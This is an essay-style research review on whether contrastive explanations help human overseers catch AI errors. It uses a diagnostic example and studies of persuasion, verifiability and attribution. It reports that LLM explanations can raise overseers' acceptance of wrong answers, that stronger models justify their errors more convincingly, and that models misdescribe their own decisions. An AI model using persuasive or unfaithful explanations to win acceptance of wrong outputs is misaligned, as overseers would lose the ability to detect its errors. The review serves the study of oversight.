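An overseer who draws conclusions from which causes an explanation mentions could be misled when a program selects them. Suppose the screen shows "pneumonia, because of the fever" and the patient's notes also record swollen ankles. If a colleague had given this explanation, the doctor could reasonably assume that he had considered the ankles and found them unimportant. She has no grounds for that assumption if the program displays only the finding with the largest weight. Kirfel and colleagues did not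 test such a case, but they point out that listeners can't infer the causal structure from the cited cause if they know the speaker cites abnormal causes regardless of the structure. A doctor who doesn't know how the program selects its reasons may well draw the inference anyway.

### Explaining makes people compare

Contrasts may help partly because people who try to explain something start comparing cases. Edwards, Williams and colleagues studied this in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, using pictures of eight cartoon robots, four labelled "Glorp" and four "Drent". Two easily noticed rules, one based on body shape, each classified six of the robots correctly, while two subtler rules each classified all eight. One of the subtler rules was that Glorps' feet were pointed underneath and Drents' were flat, although every robot had a different foot shape.

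In the first experiment, 157 adults studied the robots for just under 11 minutes. Some had to explain why each robot was a Glorp or a Drent, some had to list similarities and differences between pairs of the same type, some did both, and the rest wrote down their thoughts. People were more likely to find a perfect rule when prompted to explain and less likely when prompted to compare pairs. Only 8 of the 39 people asked just to compare pairs found one. People asked only to explain reported doing more comparing than those asked only to compare, at 5.5 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

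A why-question about a category seems to contain a contrast. Edwards and colleagues, citing Chin-Parker and Cantelon among others, suggest that people understand "why is this robot a Glorp?" as "why is it a Glorp rather than a Drent?" To answer, they must look for a feature that all the Glorps share and the Drents lack. Comparing two robots rarely reveals this feature, because any two robots differ in many irrelevant ways.

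The later experiments support this account, though not perfectly. In the second, with 497 people, those who compared all four robots of a type found a perfect rule more often than those who compared pairs, but those who explained the whole group did better still. In the third, with 284 people, the difference between the two kinds of comparison was not statistically significant. Explaining raised the odds of finding a perfect rule to about 2.5 times those of a control group, or 2.1 times after adjusting for how much whole-group comparing people reported. Comparison therefore accounts for some of the benefit of explaining but probably not most of it, and this estimate depends on self-reports.

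Other experiments suggest that comparing two cases can help people learn if the cases are well chosen. In one, described by Edwards and colleagues, Hoyos and Gentner asked six-year-olds why a model building with a diagonal brace was strong. Children who also saw a very similar building without the brace were the most likely to mention the brace. This is close to Lipton's difference condition, because the two buildings had few other differences that could explain the braced building's strength. In another experiment, by Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi, people learned more by comparing a mistaken model of the circulatory system with an expert's than by explaining the expert's model. The mistaken model matched what the learners already believed, much as a foil may match what a doctor had expected.

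In the robot experiments, though, people worked out the explanations themselves, whereas an overseer usually reads one that someone or something else has produced. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separated coming up with a hypothesis from judging it, and found that explaining helps people come up with hypotheses. A doctor who reads "fever, and a shadow on only one side" hasn't had to work out an explanation, and may never think of a clot.

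### Looking for reasons against an answer

Research on correcting biased judgment gives another reason for optimism. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argued that many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. It tested this in two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people assess new evidence on a social issue and the other on how they test their impression of someone's personality.

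Some participants received instructions to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests that people need a specific task, because they can want to be fair without knowing what to look for.

The method has also worked with experts. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is a poor guide. Psychologists call this anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in a real-world setting that experts were less affected by such a number if they first listed arguments against it. An AI's recommendation may influence an overseer in a similar way, so listing arguments against it might help too.

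Considering the opposite is different from reading a contrastive explanation, so these results are not evidence for contrastive explanations in general. If a system answers "pneumonia", a doctor who considers the opposite looks for signs that the patient has heart failure instead. An explanation of why the system answered "pneumonia" rather than "heart failure" gives her only reasons to prefer pneumonia. It might remind her of heart failure and prompt her to make the case for it herself, but it might equally give her a reason to stop thinking about it.

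### What a single contrast can hide

A contrast draws attention to some differences and can draw it away from others. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo tested this with 340 adults in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*. Someone who asks why Alex ate the cake may mean why Alex rather than another person, or why the cake rather than another food. The first contrast leads to facts about people and the second to facts about food. In the experiment, each kind of fact helped predict what would happen, but the best predictions required both. People who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering the patterns it left out.

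I think this is the most worrying of these results for designers of contrastive explanations. Medical findings are more like the imperfect patterns in that experiment than like the robots' feet, since plenty of people with pneumonia have no fever and some people with heart failure do. In the first robot experiment, people who had to explain were also less likely to report the rules that worked for six robots out of eight, though they may have noticed these rules and dismissed them. According to Edwards and colleagues, earlier research by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that explaining can impair learning when no general rule exists and people must remember each case individually. People who try to explain tend to overlook exceptions or keep searching for a pattern.

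The choice of foil can change how people remember the fact. *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* found that changing the options in a choice systematically distorted people's memory of a category. A doctor who always sees pneumonia contrasted with heart failure might come to picture a typical case of pneumonia as more feverish and more confined to one lung than it really is. That would make unusual cases harder to recognise, though nobody has shown that this happens to doctors.

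### Why explanations persuade

Explanations also make claims more believable. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that explaining an event or phenomenon increases people's confidence in it. They cite, among other works, a 1991 review by the psychologist Derek Koehler. According to Koehler, someone who explains a hypothesis temporarily assumes it is true and checks how well it could fit the evidence. This changes how they interpret the evidence and what further information they look for, so they become more confident in it and less confident in its rivals, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

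A doctor who reads why the system chose pneumonia may go through the same process. To follow the explanation, she has to see the fever and the shadow as signs of pneumonia, at least briefly. Naming heart failure might counteract this by keeping another possible diagnosis in her mind. But if the explanation gives only the findings against heart failure, it could make that diagnosis seem even less likely.

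How convincing an explanation seems also depends on features that are poor guides to whether it is true. Tešić and Hahn mention that simplicity makes explanations more believable. In the first study in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Colombo, Bucher and colleagues, 2015), information about probability had almost no effect on how good people thought an explanation was when many other explanations were possible. People judged the explanation mainly by whether its causal story was credible. For the doctor, "fever and a shadow on one side suggest pneumonia" is a credible story whether pneumonia is common or rare among patients like this one. Contrastive explanations are designed to be shorter than full ones, so they have the simplicity that people find persuasive.

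### Overrating one's own understanding

People are often wrong about how well they understand an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

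Gaviria and Corredor ran a version with 255 college students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some had to remember patterns and syllables at the same time, which left them less capacity for careful thought but had no direct effect on the illusion. In a later exploratory analysis, the illusion was larger in people who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller in people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. These are correlations, so they do not show that mental effort causes or reduces the illusion.

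Having to explain how something works reduces the illusion of understanding it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues found that people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferred policy did not have these effects. The lists of findings that accompany AI recommendations look more like reasons than explanations of a mechanism, and the overseer does not have to write them.

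Reading explanations may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they think the source knows more than it does, and may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI could tell them. Neither claim comes from an experiment on checking AI outputs, but both fit the earlier findings. A doctor could read a two-line explanation about fever and shadows, feel she understands the case, and stop examining it.

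### Opposed predictions for an overseer

These mechanisms should affect an overseer's decisions differently. If a contrast works mainly by directing attention, she will look at the findings that distinguish pneumonia from heart failure and notice when they don't support the recommendation. She should then reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, so her discrimination, d′, should rise. If the contrast works mainly by persuasion, she should accept more outputs of both kinds. Her threshold for accepting would fall, but d′ would stay about the same.

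Researchers who measure only accuracy could mistake persuasion for help. If a persuasive contrast led overseer A from the first section to accept 98% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones, she would catch half as many errors as before and her d′ would barely change. But her accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 89.2% if the AI were still right 90% of the time.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the foil. If the patient has heart failure, a contrast with heart failure at least shows the doctor the right diagnosis, which she can compare with the findings. If the patient has a clot, the same contrast cannot reveal the error, and reading it may make her feel that she has already considered the alternatives. An experiment that always uses the right answer as the foil when the AI is wrong would therefore overstate how much contrasts help.

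## What explanations of a single answer do to error detection

A contrastive explanation needs to help overseers catch more errors than the one-sided explanations they usually see. It also needs to do better than the simpler option of showing them the evidence and letting them judge.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in several earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores. The researchers therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right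 on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

People who saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, with no explanation, were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less.

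Bansal and colleagues also tested something close to a contrastive explanation. Some participants saw support for the AI's two most likely answers, for example a review with its positive words highlighted in one colour and its negative words in another. In a pilot study, this display seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but in the main study it was no better overall than explaining one answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it may have made people suspect the AI without helping them find the right answer. The display showed reasons for each answer separately, so readers still had to work out what distinguished them.

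### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, which anyone can trace in a few seconds, much faster than solving the maze. Such paths did help in maze experiments, which also led to the cost-benefit account of reliance discussed later. But tracing the path can only confirm the AI's answer, not refute it, because the maze may have another way out even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

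Most explanations in the experiments offered no such check. Highlighted words show what a program relied on when it called a review positive, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. An explanation can show a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which gives the reader no cause to suspect an error. It can also show a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices may reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

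Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in only five, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, a recommendation and a confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

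A contrast might help in another version of the maze, where there are three exits and the question is which is nearest. A path to exit B proves that B is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only this path would not help people much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this, and people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

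Diagnosis, like the maze with three exits, can have more than two possible answers. A one-sided explanation covers only one of them, and a contrast with heart failure covers at most two, which still leaves out the clot.

### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually follow an answer with several sentences of support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this support on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. For each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", an invented AI. The researchers had prepared these responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came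 alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers that participants agreed with. The last two columns give discrimination and threshold, calculated from those averages.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
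|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A d′ below zero means that people were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones. This reflects the choice of questions, whose wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than their right ones.

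Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mainly made people more willing to accept whatever answer they saw. Si and colleagues had found the same in a smaller fact-checking study, discussed later. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart and barely changed how willing they were to accept answers overall.

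Participants' ratings suggest why explanations did so little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When an answer came with an explanation but no sources, people rated its justification at 5.5 out of 7 on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. This drop is consistent with the idea that reading an explanation makes people feel they have understood enough.

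Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they still went along with that answer 63% of the time. They reached the right answer in the other 37% of cases, compared with 24% when they saw links but ignored them. Participants chose when to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people clicked more often. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links do not always do.

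Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, or roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions therefore removed the extra agreement that explanations normally produced, but did little more. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three questions. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the evidence can't show whether contradictions would make people reject right answers as well.

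### Source passages instead of explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared showing people an explanation of an answer with showing them the evidence behind it. Their 162 participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods that the researchers had prepared. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to a standard search method. The third read a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

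Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer, which is enough to estimate H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

accuracy = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

acceptance = 0.7H + 0.3F

Subtracting the first from the second gives F = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6, and H can then be calculated from F. The last four columns of the table come from this calculation.

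| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Acceptance | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 0.91 | 0.26 | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 1.9 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.8 | −1.15 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident. But readers of explanations caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% for readers of the full article and 81% for readers of the passages. Discrimination was similar in all three groups, so most of this gap comes from the threshold. These estimates are rough, particularly for the explanation group. Its H is so close to 1 that a small change would noticeably change d′.

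Out of every 100 answers, people with explanations would accept about 18 wrong ones and reject one right one, while people with passages would accept about 6 wrong ones and reject 11 right ones. Which mistake does more harm depends on the job. Anyone who checks a medical or legal database would probably prefer the passages, since rechecking a correct entry usually does less harm than leaving a false one in.

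The instructions may have made the explanations more persuasive. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. Anyone who believed this had good reason to accept more answers, but the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. The difference between the groups was larger for lists and summaries than for simple facts such as a location, which are easy to look up in any format.

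Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

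Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. For right verdicts, the figures were 76%, 71% and 73%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and d′ works out at about 1 in every group. Explanations did make participants less likely to open both documents for every claim. In the group without explanations 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Participants seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries of the documents, and some said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

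Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment did not test whether that access prevents overreliance. Participants could also choose to do more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, as Kim and colleagues required. The most useful finding may be about convenience. All but three of the 208 participants opened some of the evidence, whereas most people in the study by Kim and colleagues never followed a link.

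### Balanced verifiability

The balanced verifiability measure that Zhu and colleagues proposed tests whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It also takes account of how hard each answer is to judge without the justification. A reader, either a person or a language model, first judges the answer alone. This sorts the cases into four cells:

| | Judged correctly from the answer alone | Misjudged from the answer alone |
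|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| The answer is wrong | true negative (TN) | false positive (FP) |

A reader then judges the answer with the justification. In each cell, v is the share of cases that this reader judges correctly, and the overall score is the plain average:

v_bal = ¼(v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells, which averages 0.5 regardless of the AI's accuracy. A useful justification should correct the reader's mistaken judgments in the right-hand column without undoing the correct ones in the left-hand column.

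The measure is much fairer than accuracy, but it does not fully separate discrimination from threshold. Overseers A and B from the first section had almost the same d′. If the score gave equal weight to right and wrong outputs and ignored the baseline judgments, A would get 0.575 and B 0.65, only because B is less inclined to accept. Where suspicion raises the score in this way, v_bal can increase because readers became more suspicious, even if they got no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

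Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge whether proposed answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The answers came from a set of 40, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight others with a written solution. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the solution. That is a difference of about four judgments out of 152 of each kind, which is too small to show that solutions do harm, and there was no sign that they helped. These students had passed a screening test and had three or four minutes per problem, which was often enough to work out the answer themselves.

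The written solution helped language models judging the same answers much more than it helped the students. When the models had to reply immediately, it raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. They also reached 85% with the answer alone if they could reason first. The solution seems to have replaced work that a capable reader could do alone, which may be why it didn't help the students.

The rest of the paper uses language models as readers and finds that more accurate models often justify their wrong answers more convincingly. On school arithmetic problems, the small model OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 96% of the time. The table shows how well readers judged the two models' answers.

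| Model | v_TP | v_FN | v_TN | v_FP | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Readers judged right answers well both with and without DeepSeek-V3's solutions. When the model was wrong, its solutions led them to misjudge most of the answers they had judged correctly from the answer alone.

One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90% of the time on the competition problems and had the highest v_bal of the seven models. The comparison is also confounded by difficulty, because a strong model's few mistakes probably come from harder problems, where anyone would find errors harder to see. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training contributes too. Developers often train models on which of two responses people prefer. In one small model, this step raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from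 66% to 82%, but v_FP fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Such training may make every solution more fluent, including the wrong ones. But the mistakes left after training probably also come from harder problems, so the cause is uncertain.

The cause may not matter much to an overseer. As a system improves, she encounters fewer errors, and those may come with better arguments.

### Comparing several attempts at a problem

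Rewriting the justifications to be clearer did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal prose and simpler language all lowered v_bal on the arithmetic problems. Expressing doubt only where the model had low confidence did not help either. The best policy was usually to hedge every answer or none, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

One method did work for mathematics. Zhu and colleagues gave a model the original solution and several other attempts at the same problem. The model looked for places where the attempts disagreed and judged which reasoning seemed more reliable. It then rewrote the original solution to point out doubtful steps, without changing the final answer. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of problems, with most of the gain coming from wrong answers.

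Comparing a model's solutions to the same problem resembles a contrastive explanation. If one attempt gives 42 and another gives 36, the second answer can serve as a foil, and the step where the two solutions diverge explains why the model got 42 rather than 36. Both answers actually occurred, as in Miller's question about why a system answered P this time but Q last time, so nobody has to guess which foil the reader has in mind.

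Unlike an ordinary contrastive explanation, this comparison does not start from the premise that the original answer is correct, so it can reveal reasons to prefer the foil. The model was also told to judge whether the original answer was likely to be correct. Readers may therefore have benefited as much from a second opinion as from the comparison, and the experiment did not separate the two. The readers were also language models, so the effect on human overseers is unknown.

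On factual questions the same method gave no consistent gain, and for two of the three models it lowered v_bal on a test built around common misconceptions. Mathematical steps can contradict one another in ways that a model can detect, whereas a factual claim usually needs checking against something outside the text. A model may also repeat the same factual error in every attempt, which leaves nothing to compare. For example, if a diagnostic system always overlooks clots, asking it ten times will not produce the foil that the doctor needs. A stronger model that checked each claim and marked the false ones did help with factual questions, raising v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

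### False explanations and unfaithful ones

An explanation can be false about the world or unfaithful to the model, and an overseer needs different precautions against each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly separates whether an explanation is faithful from whether it seems plausible and whether it helps the user.

Suppose a nurse typed the pneumonia patient's temperature as 39.5°C when it was 36.5°C, and the system relied on that figure. The explanation "because she has a fever" is then faithful but false, and the doctor can find the mistake by taking the patient's temperature. If she does have a fever but the system relied on the portable X-ray machine, as in the earlier example, the same explanation is true but unfaithful, and taking her temperature would not reveal the fault.

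Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much an explanation's faithfulness affects people's understanding of a model. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The lines had many other peaks and valleys, so a coloured band marked the stretch that had supposedly decided the answer. For one group the band was in the right place, and for the others it overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines.

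Participants were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct explanations, 62.5% when the overlap was 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drops from full correctness to 70% and 55% were statistically significant, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, so small improvements in faithfulness may matter little to users if the explanations are already poor.

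Even with perfect explanations, which had the band in the right place, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with the least correct explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses.

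The experiment did not test error detection, because the simulated AI was never wrong. A misplaced band misdescribed both what the AI relied on and what distinguished the classes, so the results cannot separate the effect of an unfaithful explanation from that of a false one. Baer and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness independently. Cognitive style may also affect how well people resist incorrect explanations.

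Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has to make a single decision. The study by Kim and colleagues fits this view. They obtained Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, so the explanations did not describe how Theta had reached it. Readers could still catch the error about Brazil by comparing two numbers.

Faithful explanations could be more useful over many decisions, because a doctor who learns that the system relies on the portable machine can watch for that fault with every later patient.

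## Contrasts computed from the AI model

A developer with access to a model's calculations can compute a contrast from them instead of asking a language model to write a plausible one. Such a contrast is more likely to be faithful because it starts from the numbers that produced the answer. It may still not help an overseer, and few experiments have tested whether it does.

### Splitting a score difference

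Many AI systems score each possible answer and give the one with the highest score. The system answered P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil) because P's score, s(P), was higher than Q's score, s(Q). One way to explain this choice, called attribution, is to divide the difference s(P) − s(Q) among the features of the input.

It is easiest to see in a system that adds up points for each finding. The table gives invented points for the 70-year-old patient, assuming she also has swollen ankles.

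| Finding | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Clot | Pneumonia − heart failure | Pneumonia − clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Shadow on one side | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Swollen ankles | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Breathlessness adds more to the pneumonia score than anything else, so a one-sided explanation would list it first. But it adds just as much to the heart failure and clot scores, so it cancels out when either is subtracted from the pneumonia score. The shadow contributes to the difference between the pneumonia and heart failure scores, but not to the difference between the pneumonia and clot scores.

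The differences also include the evidence against the answer. Lipton's difference condition allowed an explanation to leave out the swollen ankles, but here they count for −2.0 and exactly cancel the fever, so the recommendation depends on the shadow. This advantage is lost if the screen shows only the strongest reasons for the answer.

Systems usually convert scores to probabilities so that a gap of d between two scores gives odds of e^d to 1, where e is about 2.718. A gap of 1.5 therefore gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 for pneumonia over heart failure, and a gap of 0.5 gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1 for pneumonia over a clot. Dividing up the gap thus explains what shifted the odds between two answers, which is the kind of explanation Hitchcock proposed for outcomes that are partly due to chance.

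Neural networks do not just add up points for each feature, so attribution methods have to approximate each feature's share of the gap between s(P) and s(Q). Erasure removes one feature, recalculates both scores, and subtracts the drop in s(Q) from the drop in s(P). Gradient methods calculate how quickly the gap would change if the feature changed slightly. Erasure measures a real change in the output but has to run the model again for every feature. The effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the shares may not add up to the whole gap.

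### A language model's next word

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from tens of thousands of candidates. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted erasure and two gradient methods to this setting. Their main example is the text "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution gives most of the credit to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but fits "crying" and "walking" just as well. The contrastive method picks out "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

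Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences where one word determines which version is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive methods generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary methods did, and their advantage tended to grow when that word was further from the word being predicted. The ordinary methods did not always beat random scores.

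When an answer is longer, it is harder to decide which output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the words a model has already written are both its output and part of the input for its next word. If a system writes two paragraphs about infection before naming pneumonia, an attribution for the word "pneumonia" may correctly point to those paragraphs. But the doctor probably wants to know which of the patient's findings led to the whole response.

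*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses score differences to study the mistakes small language models make on standard tests. One model, told to write a travel itinerary without commas, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers divided the gap between the scores for the comma and the word "and" among the words in the input. The word "commas" in the instruction did not lower the gap in the smallest model but clearly lowered it in a larger one.

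Tan and colleagues first found the earliest wrong token, using votes from four other language models and checks by people. As the foil, they sought an alternative token that corrected the model's output when substituted and scored at least 1 lower than the wrong token. They found such a pair for 41% of failures in mathematics and 17% to 21% in the other three tests. Most of the cases with a pair outside mathematics showed a recognisable pattern, most often too little weight on relevant words, but many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained.

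This method suits someone who already knows that something has gone wrong, such as a developer with the correct answers, rather than an overseer who is still looking for the error. Lipton likewise already knew that something was wrong when he asked about his smoking car.

### Removing what two answers share

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the inside of the network. Just before its last step, a network that sorts inputs into classes represents each input as a list of numbers, h. It calculates the score for each answer by multiplying these numbers by that answer's weights and adding up the results. If the weights are w_P for the fact and w_Q for the foil, the gap between the scores depends only on how far h extends in the direction u = w_P − w_Q. The method keeps that part of h and discards the rest:

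C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose h = (5, 1), w_P = (2, 3) and w_Q = (2, 1). The scores are 13 and 11, and u = (0, 2). The formula gives C(h) = (0, 1), which removes the 5 because it added 10 to both scores. The new scores are 3 and 1, so the gap is still 2.

Jacovi and colleagues can then remove a feature and measure how much the fact's probability falls as a share of the combined probability of fact and foil. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are known to take a poor shortcut by answering "follows" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Removing the information about repeated words lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". A developer or overseer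 who looked only at the contrast with "contradicts" would miss the shortcut, much as a doctor would miss the portable X-ray machine if all the comparison patients had been X-rayed with one too.

### Changing the input until the answer changes

All these methods compare two outputs for the same input, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a different input. Removing the fever from the invented example leaves pneumonia with 2.5 points, heart failure with 3.0 and a clot with 3.5, so the output would change to "clot". Removing the shadow as well would change the scores to 1.5, 3.5 and 2.5, in the same order, and the output to "heart failure".

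When there are only two possible answers, or when the search accepts only changes that lead to the chosen foil, a counterfactual and a score difference both compare the model's answer with the same alternative, but their content can still differ. If pneumonia and heart failure were the only options, removing the fever would be enough to change the answer, so a minimal counterfactual would mention only the fever. The score difference would also include the shadow and the ankles.

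*Why this and not that?* (2025) connects the two formally. Under one of its definitions, an explanation is the shortest set of three statements: one that stays fixed, one that is true of the actual input, and one that replaces the second. The first and second together must guarantee P and exclude Q, while the first and third must guarantee Q and exclude P. In the hospital example, the patient's swollen ankles might stay fixed while "fever and a shadow on one side" is replaced by "no fever and no shadow on one side". The explanation shows both what distinguished the answers and what would have produced the foil.

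For text, programs usually find counterfactuals by changing words, such as "terrible" to "great" in a film review, and running the model again. Asking a language model what would have changed its answer is easier, but Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found the replies unreliable in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, on predicting income, house prices and heart disease using two to four facts. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run every one and find the smallest change that actually altered the answer.

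When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. In the housing task, o3 often had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million. In 46% of these cases, it described the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, models asked for a smallest possible change found one only 15% of the time.

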